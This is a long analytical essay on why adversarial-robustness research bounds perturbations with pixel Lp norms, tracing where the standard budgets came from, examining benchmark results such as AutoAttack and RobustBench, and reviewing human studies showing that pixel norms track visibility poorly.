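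A norm bound makes a robustness claim testable. If a paper claims that its model labels 70% of the test images correctly under any L∞ change of up to 8/255, anyone can try to refute the claim, and a short program can check whether their attack stays within the bound. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to the bound that the defence claims. If a defence claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, they don't count an attack with an L∞ norm of 0.1 as a break, though they think it is useful to publish because it may show that the defence has little practical value.

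Researchers also value worst-case search for reasons unrelated to security. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one deliberately might succeed.

These arguments support using a bound that researchers can state exactly and compute, but it need not be a pixel norm. A claim of robustness to "any rotation of up to 30 degrees" is just as falsifiable, and so is a claim of robustness to "no change that more than half of viewers notice", though testing the second would take far more work. Carlini and colleagues accept that the right distance depends on the task. They suggest L0 for data with only two possible values, and for malware they, like Goodfellow, would drop the requirement that the altered input stay close to the original.

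### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A precise claim about a defence can still be wrong if its inventors tested it with a weak attack, which was very common. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning, and ran it on 49 published defences. Three of the attacks use the model's gradients and the fourth uses only its outputs. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

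Measured accuracy at a fixed budget still depends on the attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a model that, at 8/255, kept 51.31% accuracy against 50 steps of projected gradient descent but only 42.43% against AutoAttack.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare models at fixed norms and budgets. Bunzel (2026) reports the sizes of the leaderboard's four tracks in *VanillaBench*, a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust.

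| Dataset | Norm and budget | Models | Best accuracy under attack | Attack behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 73.71% | Strongest known |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% | Strongest known |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | AutoAttack |

The two scores from AutoAttack alone may be slightly too high. Both belong to models with the same add-on, which suppresses small variations inside a trained network. On the CIFAR-10 L∞ track, the add-on appeared to raise one model's score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an attack adapted to it lowered the score to 68.94%, below where it was before the add-on. Adapted attacks also lowered a second model's score from 75.28% to 73.10% and, on CIFAR-100, a third's from 44.78% to 42.25%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, anticipates this problem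 and invites researchers to submit adapted attacks so that defences don't become tuned to AutoAttack.

Shared benchmarks are probably the best practical argument for norms. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 2018 model by Mądry and colleagues still scores 44.04%, close to the 46% originally reported, and the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues scores 73.71%. Four other published defences on the same list score below 2%. Without a shared perturbation budget, nobody could confidently say that the field had improved or which papers to ignore. The list also marks seven models whose creators used 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

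For a benchmark, it matters much more that everyone uses the same perturbation budget than that the budget is the right one. According to an early version of its front page, RobustBench started with L∞ and L2 because these were the most studied settings. This argument from precedent explains why a newcomer should report the same numbers as everyone else, but it would in time have applied equally to a benchmark built on some other distance.

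### A minimum that any robust model should meet

Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats well, but they defend it as a necessary first step. They write that robustness in a norm ball doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a lack of robustness in a norm ball "almost certainly" implies a lack of robustness to realistic attacks.

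The argument assumes that a realistic attacker can make every change the norm ball allows. An attacker who can rotate an image, draw on it or replace the background can presumably also change its pixels by a few levels. If so, that attacker can do at least as much damage as the norm-bounded one, and a model's accuracy inside the ball is an upper limit on its accuracy against realistic attacks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which scores 0% at 8/255, would then have no robustness of any kind.

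This argument is persuasive when the attacker uploads an image file. It is weaker when the attacker puts a sticker on a road sign, because the camera, weather and viewing angle affect how the sticker appears in the image. That attacker can make large changes in one place but can't set every pixel to within a few levels, and so can't produce every perturbation in the norm ball. Carlini and colleagues themselves point out that most research assumes direct control of the pixels.

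The argument also fails for images in the ball that have changed class, because a model is not wrong to change its answer on those. The human labelling of CIFAR-10 found some such images even at 8/255. A researcher who wanted a true minimum would therefore choose a small budget, which is also more likely to be within every attacker's reach. Goodfellow's argument about copying labels instead favours the largest ball that keeps the class. The two reasons therefore conflict when a paper uses both to justify one value of ε.

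It is also unclear how much a model gains from going well past the minimum. Goodfellow says that finding a practical way to test models in more realistic scenarios is one of the best things anyone could do for the field. RobustBench added a track for common image corruptions, but its adversarial tracks all still use Lp balls. Bunzel found that the newest model on those tracks dated from 2024.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images, which papers rarely mention. Bunzel compared them with undefended networks of the same or a similar design and found that accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 L2 track, 7.6 on the CIFAR-10 L∞ track, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. A company whose attackers never stay inside the norm ball would lose this accuracy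 for very little benefit.

### Robust to one norm, weak in another

If resisting small L∞ changes is a minimum requirement, then so is resisting small L1 and L2 changes, because an attacker who can edit the image file can make those too. Training against one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to the others. On a 32 × 32 colour image, an L1 budget of 12, a common choice, lets an attacker move 12 values across their whole range, and each of those changes is about 32 times larger than an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an L1 norm of about 96, which is eight times the L1 budget. Neither ball contains the other, so training on one leaves out many of the images in the other.

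Attackers have exploited the reliance on a single norm from early on. In 2017, as Carlini and colleagues note, Sharma and Chen used an L1-based attack that exceeded the L∞ bound of the digit model by Mądry and colleagues. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks and reports worst-case failures that testing under a single norm misses.

Shirian and colleagues report more mixed results. Training against L∞ attacks clearly helped against L1 attacks with a modest budget. On ImageNet, their main attack with an L1 budget of 20 fooled an undefended vision transformer on 63.5% of images and an L∞-trained transformer of a different design on only 21%. The attack stayed successful on the undefended transformer even when no pixel value could change by more than 4 levels, but on the L∞-trained one it needed that limit removed. L∞ training seems to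 have protected the model against small changes to individual values but not large ones, although a second L1 attack didn't show the same pattern.

Some researchers train against several norms together and report union accuracy, the share of images a model labels correctly under attack in every one of those norms. An older method, MSD, tries the best step for each norm at every stage of the attack and keeps whichever raises the loss most. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each image.

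| Union accuracy under L1, L2 and L∞ | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSD | 15.21% | 35.84% |
| ERMC, another older method | 15.86% | 37.52% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 18.23% | 39.65% |

*S2O* (2026) notes that union accuracy can never exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm, and in practice it is often well below that. On CIFAR-100, the new method kept 28.40% accuracy against L1 attacks, but L2 or L∞ attacks caused it to misclassify more than a third of the images it had classified correctly under L1. Because attacks under different norms succeed on different images, a good score under one norm is little help in identifying which images are safe.

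Using three norms also means choosing three budgets, and there's no rule for converting one into another. *S2O* gives results for two combinations, both with an L1 budget of 12. One uses 2/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, and the other uses 8/255 in L∞ and 1.5 in L2. Even the union of the three balls leaves out slight rotations.

### Choosing p for other reasons

Researchers who justify a norm by convenience can pick whichever p suits their purpose. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* picks p to stabilise training. Training on single-step attacks takes little compute, but at larger perturbation budgets it can suddenly collapse, leaving a model that does well on ordinary images and has almost no robustness. At a budget of 12/255 on CIFAR-10, models trained with the sign step had 80% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under AutoAttack. Replacing the sign step with an Lp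 step gave 71% and 32%. Stable training is a sound engineering reason to choose a p, but it has nothing to do with attackers or viewers.

Duhme and colleagues asked which p gives perturbations that are both sparse, with most of the change in a few values, and smooth, with little difference between neighbouring pixels. They attacked nine networks on four datasets with p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. To make the attacks equally effective, they set the budget for each p so that the attack cut the model's accuracy to a third of its original level.

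They measured sparsity with two existing formulas, including the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality. To measure smoothness, they blurred the perturbation and checked how much it changed, since blurring hardly alters an already smooth pattern. They also checked how well the slopes around each pixel predicted its value. They then rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p that made the lowest score as high as possible.

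The best values of p mostly fell between 1.3 and 1.5. Convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while transformers tended towards 1.4 or 1.5, and one transformer averaged 1.7 after adversarial training. Smoothness stopped improving at about 1.4. Sparsity peaked at about 1.3, although people usually expect it to be greatest at p = 1. This is partly because Duhme and colleagues had to use a different attack at exactly p = 1, which produced less sparse perturbations for most models than the general attack did at p = 1.01. The rescaling also matters, because it makes a slight difference in one measure count as much as a large difference in another.

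The usual choices of 1 and 2 are rarely the best by this criterion, but the criterion is only a stand-in for visibility. Duhme and colleagues call sparsity and smoothness important for how an adversarial example looks, but they did not show any of their images to participants. Their measures also ignore the picture underneath the perturbation. A faint blotch would get the same score on a clear sky, where it stands out, and on gravel, where it would be hard to see. The pixel patch that Sen and colleagues tested was sparse, and smooth except at its edges, yet people spotted it.

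Shirian and colleagues come closer to the question of visibility. On ImageNet, they compared capped and uncapped L1 attacks with the same total change. Capping reduced the median largest change from 117 levels to 4 and spread the change over roughly 1,770 values instead of 215. For their main attack, a cap of 4/255 also reduced two learned perceptual distances between the altered and original images, by 68% and 62%. These distances are trained to agree with human judgements of similarity. They say explicitly that this supports lower measured distortion, not invisibility to people. The right cap also varied from 2/255 to 32/255 across attacks and undefended models, so their results don't give a general rule for replacing one fixed budget with another.

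## Adopting a norm because earlier papers used it

Many papers on adversarial examples don't argue for their choice of norm. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Of those 27, 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, 50% used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

These figures are rough, because half of 27 isn't a whole number, so Sen and colleagues must have rounded. Moving a single paper between groups would change a share by almost four percentage points. Each of the 27 papers had over 100 citations, and such a sample favours papers that set precedents over papers that follow them, so the share that follows precedent could be higher in the literature as a whole. Sen and colleagues also don't list the papers or give the rules they used to sort them, so readers can't check the result.

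Some of the reasons researchers give don't fit easily into the three groups. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, justified their norm by the precision of pixels. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the survey, repeats the percentages and adds that many researchers "readily admit" to choosing norms for mathematical convenience. A paper that openly gave that reason would not clearly belong to any of the three groups.

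*Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019), which surveys 66 papers on attacks, 28 of them on image classification, is the closest thing to a larger count. It reports that most attacks measure distance with an Lp norm, but it doesn't count the reasons researchers gave for choosing one. The survey by Sen and colleagues is therefore good evidence that following precedent is common, but weak evidence of how common it is.

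### How a reason changed as others cited it

Borrowing a reason from an earlier paper is fine if that paper gives the reason. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues justified L∞ by the limited precision of cameras and file formats, not by human eyesight. They call the change to their best-known picture "imperceptibly small", but it was slightly less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner write that they rely on previous work suggesting that Lp norms are "reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance", and they refer readers to a later passage that describes who had used each norm. The researchers who proposed defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner set out to break, had argued for L0. Szegedy and colleagues had used L2 in the first work on adversarial examples. Goodfellow, in a separate work from the 2014 paper, had argued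 that L∞ was the best choice.

Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly and that they "pass no judgement" on which is best. They use these three norms because most existing work had picked one of them and because the creators of defensive distillation had claimed security under two of them. They leave constructing a better metric to future work.

A reader who follows the reference for evidence about perception finds a list of which papers used which norms. One study did test L0 changes with people, asking 349 online workers to read altered digits. It showed that people could still read the digits, not that they failed to notice the changes.

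Carlini and Wagner also describe the ε in Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method as small enough "to be undetectable". That description fits the picture with a change of less than one level, but not the budget of 64 levels that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits.

The paper also shows how hard it is to sort papers by their reason for choosing a norm, because its early passage fits with those that assume a match with perception and its later passage with those that follow earlier papers.

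In 2017, Mądry and colleagues cited the 2014 paper when they offered the L∞ ball as a "natural notion" for a set of perturbations meant to capture perceptual similarity. The citation suggests that the 2014 paper supports L∞ as a measure of perceptual similarity, but its argument was about what a sensor records. They also called for better notions of similarity, but later papers could adopt their set-up without repeating that caution.

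Two papers from 2019 show how settled the use of these norms had become. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* explains that researchers usually assume adversarial examples to be indistinguishable from the originals, cites two earlier papers for this, and concludes that the attacker "can only make small changes". It then adopts the "well-defined and widely used" norms. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* says that because imperceptibility is difficult to measure, researchers often approximate it with a p-norm, but it cites no source for how good the approximation is. Measuring imperceptibility is indeed difficult, but researchers would have to do it at least a few times to find out how far off the approximation is.

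### Where the standard budgets came from

The papers by Goodfellow and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues, together with two from 2016 by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, contain early uses of every budget that later became standard. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed them with a phone to see whether the attacks survived. A few months later, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, they trained a large ImageNet network to resist attacks.

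| Dataset and budget | Early use | Reason given there |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Each pixel stands for ink or no ink, and people can read the altered digits |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None |
| ImageNet, 16 levels | Kurakin and colleagues, July 2016 | People see a small noise at most, and attacks already work |
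| ImageNet, 4 levels | Kurakin and colleagues, November 2016, as one of four test values | None |

Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 128 levels on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At the largest budgets, the fast gradient sign method made pictures unrecognisable even to people. The researchers then limited the rest of their experiments to 16 levels or less, because people would perceive such changes only as a small noise, "if perceived at all", and because attacks could already cause many errors within that limit.

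The remark about noise was their judgement, and they report no test with participants. It is also weaker than the definition in their introduction, where an adversarial image is "perceptually indistinguishable" from the original. A viewer who sees a little noise may find the picture unsuspicious but can still tell it from the original. The second reason is about the attack rather than the viewer, since a budget at which attacks rarely worked would have made for a poor experiment. They chose 16 as a ceiling for their own tests and did not recommend it as a standard.

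In the November paper, Kurakin and colleagues limited the L∞ norm "as done by Goodfellow et al." and tested limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. The usual limit on ImageNet is now 4 levels. Their results suggest a practical reason why researchers might have settled on a small number, although the paper doesn't give it. Against their strongest attack, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 78.3% on unaltered images to 23.3% at 2 levels, 5.5% at 4, and 0.7% at 16. Four levels were already enough to break an undefended model, and a larger limit would have made it harder for any defence to show progress.

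None of these papers gives a reason for moving from 0.25 to 0.3 on MNIST. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* retested the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues at seven budgets from 0.05 to 0.5, and 0.3 stood out only because a side effect was strongest there. The attack used the correct label to build its pattern, and the classifier had learnt to recover the label from the pattern, which helped it on 79 of 10,000 test digits at 0.3. The following year, Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at 0.3 without explaining why.

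They did argue for an upper limit. In discussing a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, they pointed out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. This rules out 0.7 but leaves 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4 equally acceptable. The choice mattered because their model kept 89% accuracy at 0.3 against the strongest attack they tried, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets.

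Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that rounding each MNIST pixel to black or white gave models about as robust as those of Mądry and colleagues, without any adversarial training. They suggest this may be why success on MNIST had been so hard to repeat on ImageNet.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels, again without giving a reason. They may have taken it from the doubling scale for ImageNet, which also includes 8, but they don't say so. In the 2020 version of their paper, Sen and colleagues use 8 levels for their own illustrations because it is "commonly used", and cite two papers for that. Their choice is easier to defend than most, since they are criticising the convention and have to test the number that people actually use.

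A shared perturbation budget can also affect the models that researchers build. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget, so they drew a random budget for each training image, from 0 to 16 pixel levels. Mądry and colleagues' stronger training method mostly solved this problem for smaller budgets, at which their models did at least as well as at the training budget, but not for larger ones.

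The papers behind these numbers share many authors, so they are less independent than a list of citations suggests. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the 2014 paper, both 2016 papers and *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, as well as the 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues. Although he helped set the convention, he did not take it as a description of real attackers. In his 2018 lecture, he reminded his audience that the norm ball "is not the real game".

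### Good reasons to follow precedent

Using a norm because others did can be reasonable. The creators of defensive distillation had reported that it cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and they had argued for its security under L0 and later L∞. To refute them, Carlini and Wagner had to attack under the same norms. Their attacks succeeded on 100% of images, and nobody could dismiss the result by saying that the changes were of the wrong kind. This reason doesn't apply to L2, which the defence's creators had not used, so the only remaining reason for using it is that other papers did.

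*Ensemble Adversarial Training* is an even clearer case. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues adopt L∞ because it is "well-studied". They state that robustness to it is "of course not an end-goal" and say they use the standard set-up to expose the limits of earlier training methods. They then test the ImageNet network from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and keep that paper's perturbation budget, which they write as 16/256.

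Kurakin and colleagues had found that their network resisted single-step attacks, and had expected it to resist attackers with no access to the model as well. When Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues computed single-step perturbations from the network's own gradients, it misclassified 26.6% of the altered images. When they computed the perturbations on four other networks instead, it misclassified between 35.2% and 36.3%. An attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the network's gradients must have been misleading. The network had learned to make the attack used in training less effective, and had gained much less robustness than it seemed.

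Keeping the old budget made this a direct comparison. With a budget of 24 levels, for example, a defender could have replied that the network failed only because the attack was larger.

Contest scores, like those on RobustBench, are comparable only under a shared perturbation limit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised in 2017. The organisers ran every team's attack against every team's defence, using a secret set of 5,000 images for the final. An attack's score depended on how often it fooled the defences, and a defence's score on how many images it labelled correctly.

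Some papers give only this kind of reason. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) lists attacks that fall outside any small norm bound, including patterned T-shirts, hats, glasses and make-up, but "still" uses norm-bounded attacks because they are well defined for evaluating the defence. This reason is true, though readers may also want a test against the other attacks the paper lists.

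One way to separate good uses of an inherited norm from bad ones is to suppose that everyone could easily see a change of 16 levels. The network from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* would still have misleading gradients, defensive distillation would still be broken, and the contest would still have a winner, because none of these results depends on what people can see. But a paper that had presented its defence as protection against changes people can't see would lose its main claim, and citing an earlier paper that used the same norm doesn't help to establish that claim.

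Researchers can't rerun every experiment, so citing earlier work is a fair way to justify a norm if the citations lead to an experiment. For L2 and L∞, the citations traced here lead to sample pictures, an argument about sensors, and the judgement that a change of 16 levels looks like a small amount of noise. Each of these justifications was probably sound for its own images, but the difficulty of seeing a change of less than one level is poor support for a change more than 16 times as large.

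Testing is also affordable. Sen and colleagues paid 68 online participants $5 each, or $340 before any fees. They tested only three photographs, so their study couldn't establish a general rule for all images. But researchers who call their own images imperceptible need only check a sample of those images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) ran such a check by showing people pairs of natural and altered pictures to find out how visible each attack was.

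### What papers write now

Some recent documents, such as NIST's 2025 taxonomy, still repeat the old claim. Others are more careful, and a single paper can do both. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) released 216,000 altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated images. In the abstract, they warn that malicious actors can evade detectors "through imperceptible perturbations". In the body, they write that an L∞ bound alone doesn't show how much a perturbation distorts an image, and they decline to call their own perturbations imperceptible.

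They base this on two computed measures. LPIPS is a learned distance on which identical images score 0, and SSIM is a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. These are the averages over their images:

| Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Eddoubi and colleagues describe the changes at 16/255 and 32/255 as "clearly measurable". Like Shirian and colleagues, they add that even a low score doesn't show that a change is invisible to people.

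The abstract and the body don't strictly contradict each other, because the abstract is about what attackers can do and the body is about these particular images. Still, many readers will see only the abstract. The example attack doesn't need the changes to be invisible either, only a picture that looks unsuspicious. The researchers altered a fake picture that had spread on social media in 2023, and a commercial detector's rating changed from fake with 70% confidence to real with 91% confidence.

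The norm is more useful to Eddoubi and colleagues for comparing attacks with random noise. Noise within the same L∞ limits lowered the detectors' performance by 10% to 16%, while their attacks lowered it by 65% to 87%. This shows that the detectors fail because of the perturbation's design and not just its size, and the comparison holds whether or not people can see the noise or the attacks.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, a 2026 study, does not make the claim. It examines systems that use a model's confidence in its answer to a question about an image to decide whether to accept the answer or pass it to a person. The researchers altered images so that the model gave the same answer with a very different confidence. In the worst case, a filter that had worked on ordinary images accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

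Their abstract states the budget of 8/255 without describing how visible the perturbation is. In the limitations, they report that the perturbation's LPIPS distance is similar to that of cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it. Their main finding, that an attacker can change a model's confidence without changing its answer, doesn't depend on whether a viewer would notice the perturbation. The budget specifies how much the attacker could change the image.

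*RAID*, the confidence study and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* drop the perceptual claim but keep the budgets. The last of these is the 2026 paper that had people sort altered images from clean ones at 8 and 16 levels. It also ran a second test comparing four attacks at 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. They were told that exactly half had been altered and asked to pick the 20 most perturbed.

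Participants picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% of those from another, and only about 30% of those from each of the remaining two. All four attacks satisfy the limit of 16 levels that Kurakin and colleagues set in 2016 on the grounds that people would see a small noise at most. Since every image in the set came from an attack and participants had to choose half of them, the four rates were bound to average 50%. They show which attacks are more visible than others, but not how many of the images people would notice unprompted.

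## Experiments on when people notice a perturbation

Sen and colleagues ran the most direct test of pixel norms. They let participants strengthen a perturbation until they could see it, and then calculated its size under each norm, instead of testing whether people could see changes of a size chosen in advance. Psychologists call the smallest change an average observer detects the just noticeable difference.

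### What any pixel norm predicts

If a norm matched human perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be equally far from the original, whatever the changes looked like. Researchers can test this for one norm at a time, but there are infinitely many Lp norms, and ruling out L2 would leave L2.5 untested.

Sen and colleagues got around this problem with changes that move every affected value by the same number of levels, a. If such a change affects s values, its norm is

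‖δ‖ₚ = (s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p)

Two changes that affect the same number of values have the same s^(1/p), so for every p above 0 their norms are equal only if a is equal. If a pixel norm determined when people notice a change, they would notice a change to 288 values at the same strength wherever in the picture those values are, so one clear exception would rule out every p.

The formula also implies that, for any finite p, a change to more values reaches a given distance at a lower strength, so people should notice it at a lower strength too.

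### How the experiment worked

For the experiment, Sen and colleagues used three 299 × 299 pixel ImageNet photographs familiar from earlier papers on attacks: a panda, a macaw and a cat. They changed each photograph in ten ways.

| Values changed | Which values |
|---|---|
| 1 | The red value of the central pixel |
| 1 | The red value of a random pixel |
| 288 | The red values of 288 random pixels |
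| 288 | All three colours of 96 random pixels |
| 288 | Red values around the animal's eyes |
| 288 | All three colours of a central 8 × 12 patch |
| 30,603 | All three colours of a central 101 × 101 square |
| 268,203 | The whole image |
| Nearly all | A fast-gradient perturbation |
| Nearly all | A projected-gradient perturbation |

The last two came from attacks on Inception V3, scaled up or down. The other eight move values towards the middle of their range, and participants could strengthen them by up to 128 levels.

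Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people on Mechanical Turk. In each trial, a participant started from the original photograph and pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the perturbation by one level, or the left arrow key to weaken it. They submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. They knew the perturbation would change pixel values and not rotate or crop the photograph, but they didn't know which values would change. They could go back to the original at any time, and could give up if they saw no difference after 128 levels. The 30 trials and four attention checks took 33 minutes on average.

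In the attention checks, the picture stayed the same until step 20, when it suddenly became very noisy. The researchers excluded anyone who submitted before step 18 or after step 22 in any of the four checks, which left 42 participants. This rule was strict enough that someone could fail by holding the key down a little too long, so the results describe careful viewers better than casual ones.

### Same number of values, different thresholds

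On the cat image, participants noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 levels, but at a median of 37 when the 288 values were around the eyes. By Sen and colleagues' statistical test, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments if the two thresholds were really the same. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size under every pixel norm, so no choice of p can explain the difference. Pixel norms don't account for people's tendency to look at eyes.

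The panda image was a second exception. Participants noticed a change to 288 randomly scattered red values at 57.5 levels, but they noticed a change to all three colours of 96 randomly scattered pixels, which is also 288 values, at 31 levels. A pixel that changes in all three colours seems to stand out more than three pixels that change only in red.

The results for the panda image also contradict the prediction that people notice a change sooner when it affects more values. People noticed the change to the central square at a median of 6 levels, but noticed the shift of the whole image, which affects almost nine times as many values, only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the square, which a shift of the whole image lacks, was easy to see against the panda's black and white fur.

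These results refute the claim that some pixel norm exactly matches perception, but a norm could still be a useful approximation if the mismatch is small enough.

### How far off each measure is

In the 2020 version of the paper, Sen and colleagues put a number on the mismatch. For each photograph and each way of measuring distance, they divided the largest just-noticeable distance by the smallest:

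κ = (largest distance at which a change becomes noticeable) / (smallest distance at which a change becomes noticeable)

A measure that matched perception would have a ratio of 1. The experiment can only underestimate κ, because testing an eleventh kind of change could widen the range but not narrow it.

Participants gave up on 13.2% of all trials, and on about half of those where a single value changed, so Sen and colleagues calculated κ in two ways. One uses the median threshold among participants who noticed the change. The other assigns an infinite threshold to everyone who gave up and uses the first quartile, which separates the most sensitive quarter of participants from the rest.

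They also tested three kinds of measure that aren't pixel norms. Earth mover's distance treats each image as a collection of values and measures how much work it would take to turn one collection into the other. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows. Because it is higher for more similar images, they subtracted it from 1. For network features, they measured the distance between the 2,048 numbers that Inception V3's last hidden layer produces for each image.

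| Measure | Panda, median | Macaw, median | Cat, median | Panda, quartile | Macaw, quartile | Cat, quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 | 84,379 | 23,752 | 31,787 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 | 163 | 45.9 | 61.4 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 20.3 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 | 17.1 | 21.6 | 24.2 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 | 79,777 | 23,300 | 30,031 |
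| 1 − structural similarity | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 | 16,353 | 255,502 | 68,609 |
| Network features, L1 | 476 | 854 | 389 | 577 | 442 | 341 |
| Network features, L2 | 512 | 683 | 381 | 704 | 355 | 329 |
| Network features, L∞ | 575 | 627 | 355 | 496 | 341 | 297 |

The paper gives the macaw's first L1 ratio as 499,559, but this is almost certainly a misprint, since the L2 and L3 ratios for the same photograph imply 49,559.

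L3 and L∞ do far better than L2, and L1 does far worse. Still, the best ratio in the table is 5.7, and most of the L3 and L∞ ratios are between 10 and 25. The largest L∞ budget that keeps one kind of change unnoticed can be more than ten times too large for another kind.

The huge L1 and L2 ratios come from the single-value changes. The panda's L1, L2 and L3 ratios are exactly those between a shift of the whole image by 9.5 levels and a change of 34.5 levels to one value. But about half the participants never saw the single-value changes, and the median leaves those people out. Some of the others may have been guessing, since they expected to find something and were looking for one red value in a picture of nearly 90,000 pixels. The threshold of 34.5 levels is therefore probably much too low for an average viewer, and a higher one would reduce the L1, L2 and L3 ratios.

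The table below leaves out the single-value changes to make the comparison fairer. It covers the five other changes to the panda image for which Sen and colleagues report median thresholds, with distances in levels.

| Just-noticeable change to the panda | L1 | L2 | L3 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 scattered red values | 16,560 | 976 | 380 | 57.5 |
| 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
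| Central 101 × 101 square | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
| Whole image | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |
| Fast-gradient perturbation | 1,068,581 | about 2,070 | about 258 | 4 |
| Largest divided by smallest | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 14.4 |

L2 now does better than L∞, and L3 is only about a factor of three from perfect. The remaining changes (around the eyes, in the central patch and from projected gradient descent) could widen these ratios, but the ranking of L2 and L∞ clearly depends on which changes a researcher includes. L∞ doesn't depend on how many values change, so it is the same for a few hundred scattered values as for the whole picture if each value shifts by the same amount. L2 grows with every additional value changed, and seems to give too much weight to faint changes that cover the whole picture.

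In a second comparison of the measures, Sen and colleagues pooled all the just-noticeable pictures for a photograph and divided each distance by the photograph's distance from a black image. They judged L3 the best measure because its distances varied least. Papers on attacks rarely use L3, and p = 3 is well above the values between 1.3 and 1.5 that Duhme and colleagues found best for sparsity and smoothness.

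None of the other measures did as well as L3. Earth mover's distance has almost the same ratios as L1, which makes sense because this version ignores where the values are in the picture, so if every value moves a little, the work required is roughly the total change. Structural similarity averages over windows, and a single changed value affects very few of them, so the smallest distance is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large.

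Network features have a different problem, because an attack on the network can move them a long way before people notice. On the macaw, scattered red dots became noticeable at a feature distance of 1.8, but the projected-gradient perturbation became noticeable only at 13.6. The attack had searched for changes that move the features of that same network. A defender who limits feature distance in the network under attack would have to allow for this. The result doesn't rule out using features from another network, or features adjusted to fit human judgements.

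### Errors in both directions at a budget of 8 levels

Sen and colleagues illustrate the practical consequence with L∞ and the common budget of 8 levels. In the cat image, participants noticed the small central patch at a median of 35 levels, but Inception V3 began to misclassify the cat as a lynx at 20. Between 20 and 34 levels, the classifier is wrong and an average viewer doesn't notice the patch, yet all of these images lie outside the norm ball. A defender who trains and tests only inside the ball would miss them. The error is mild, since a lynx is also a cat, but nobody had optimised the patch to fool the network.

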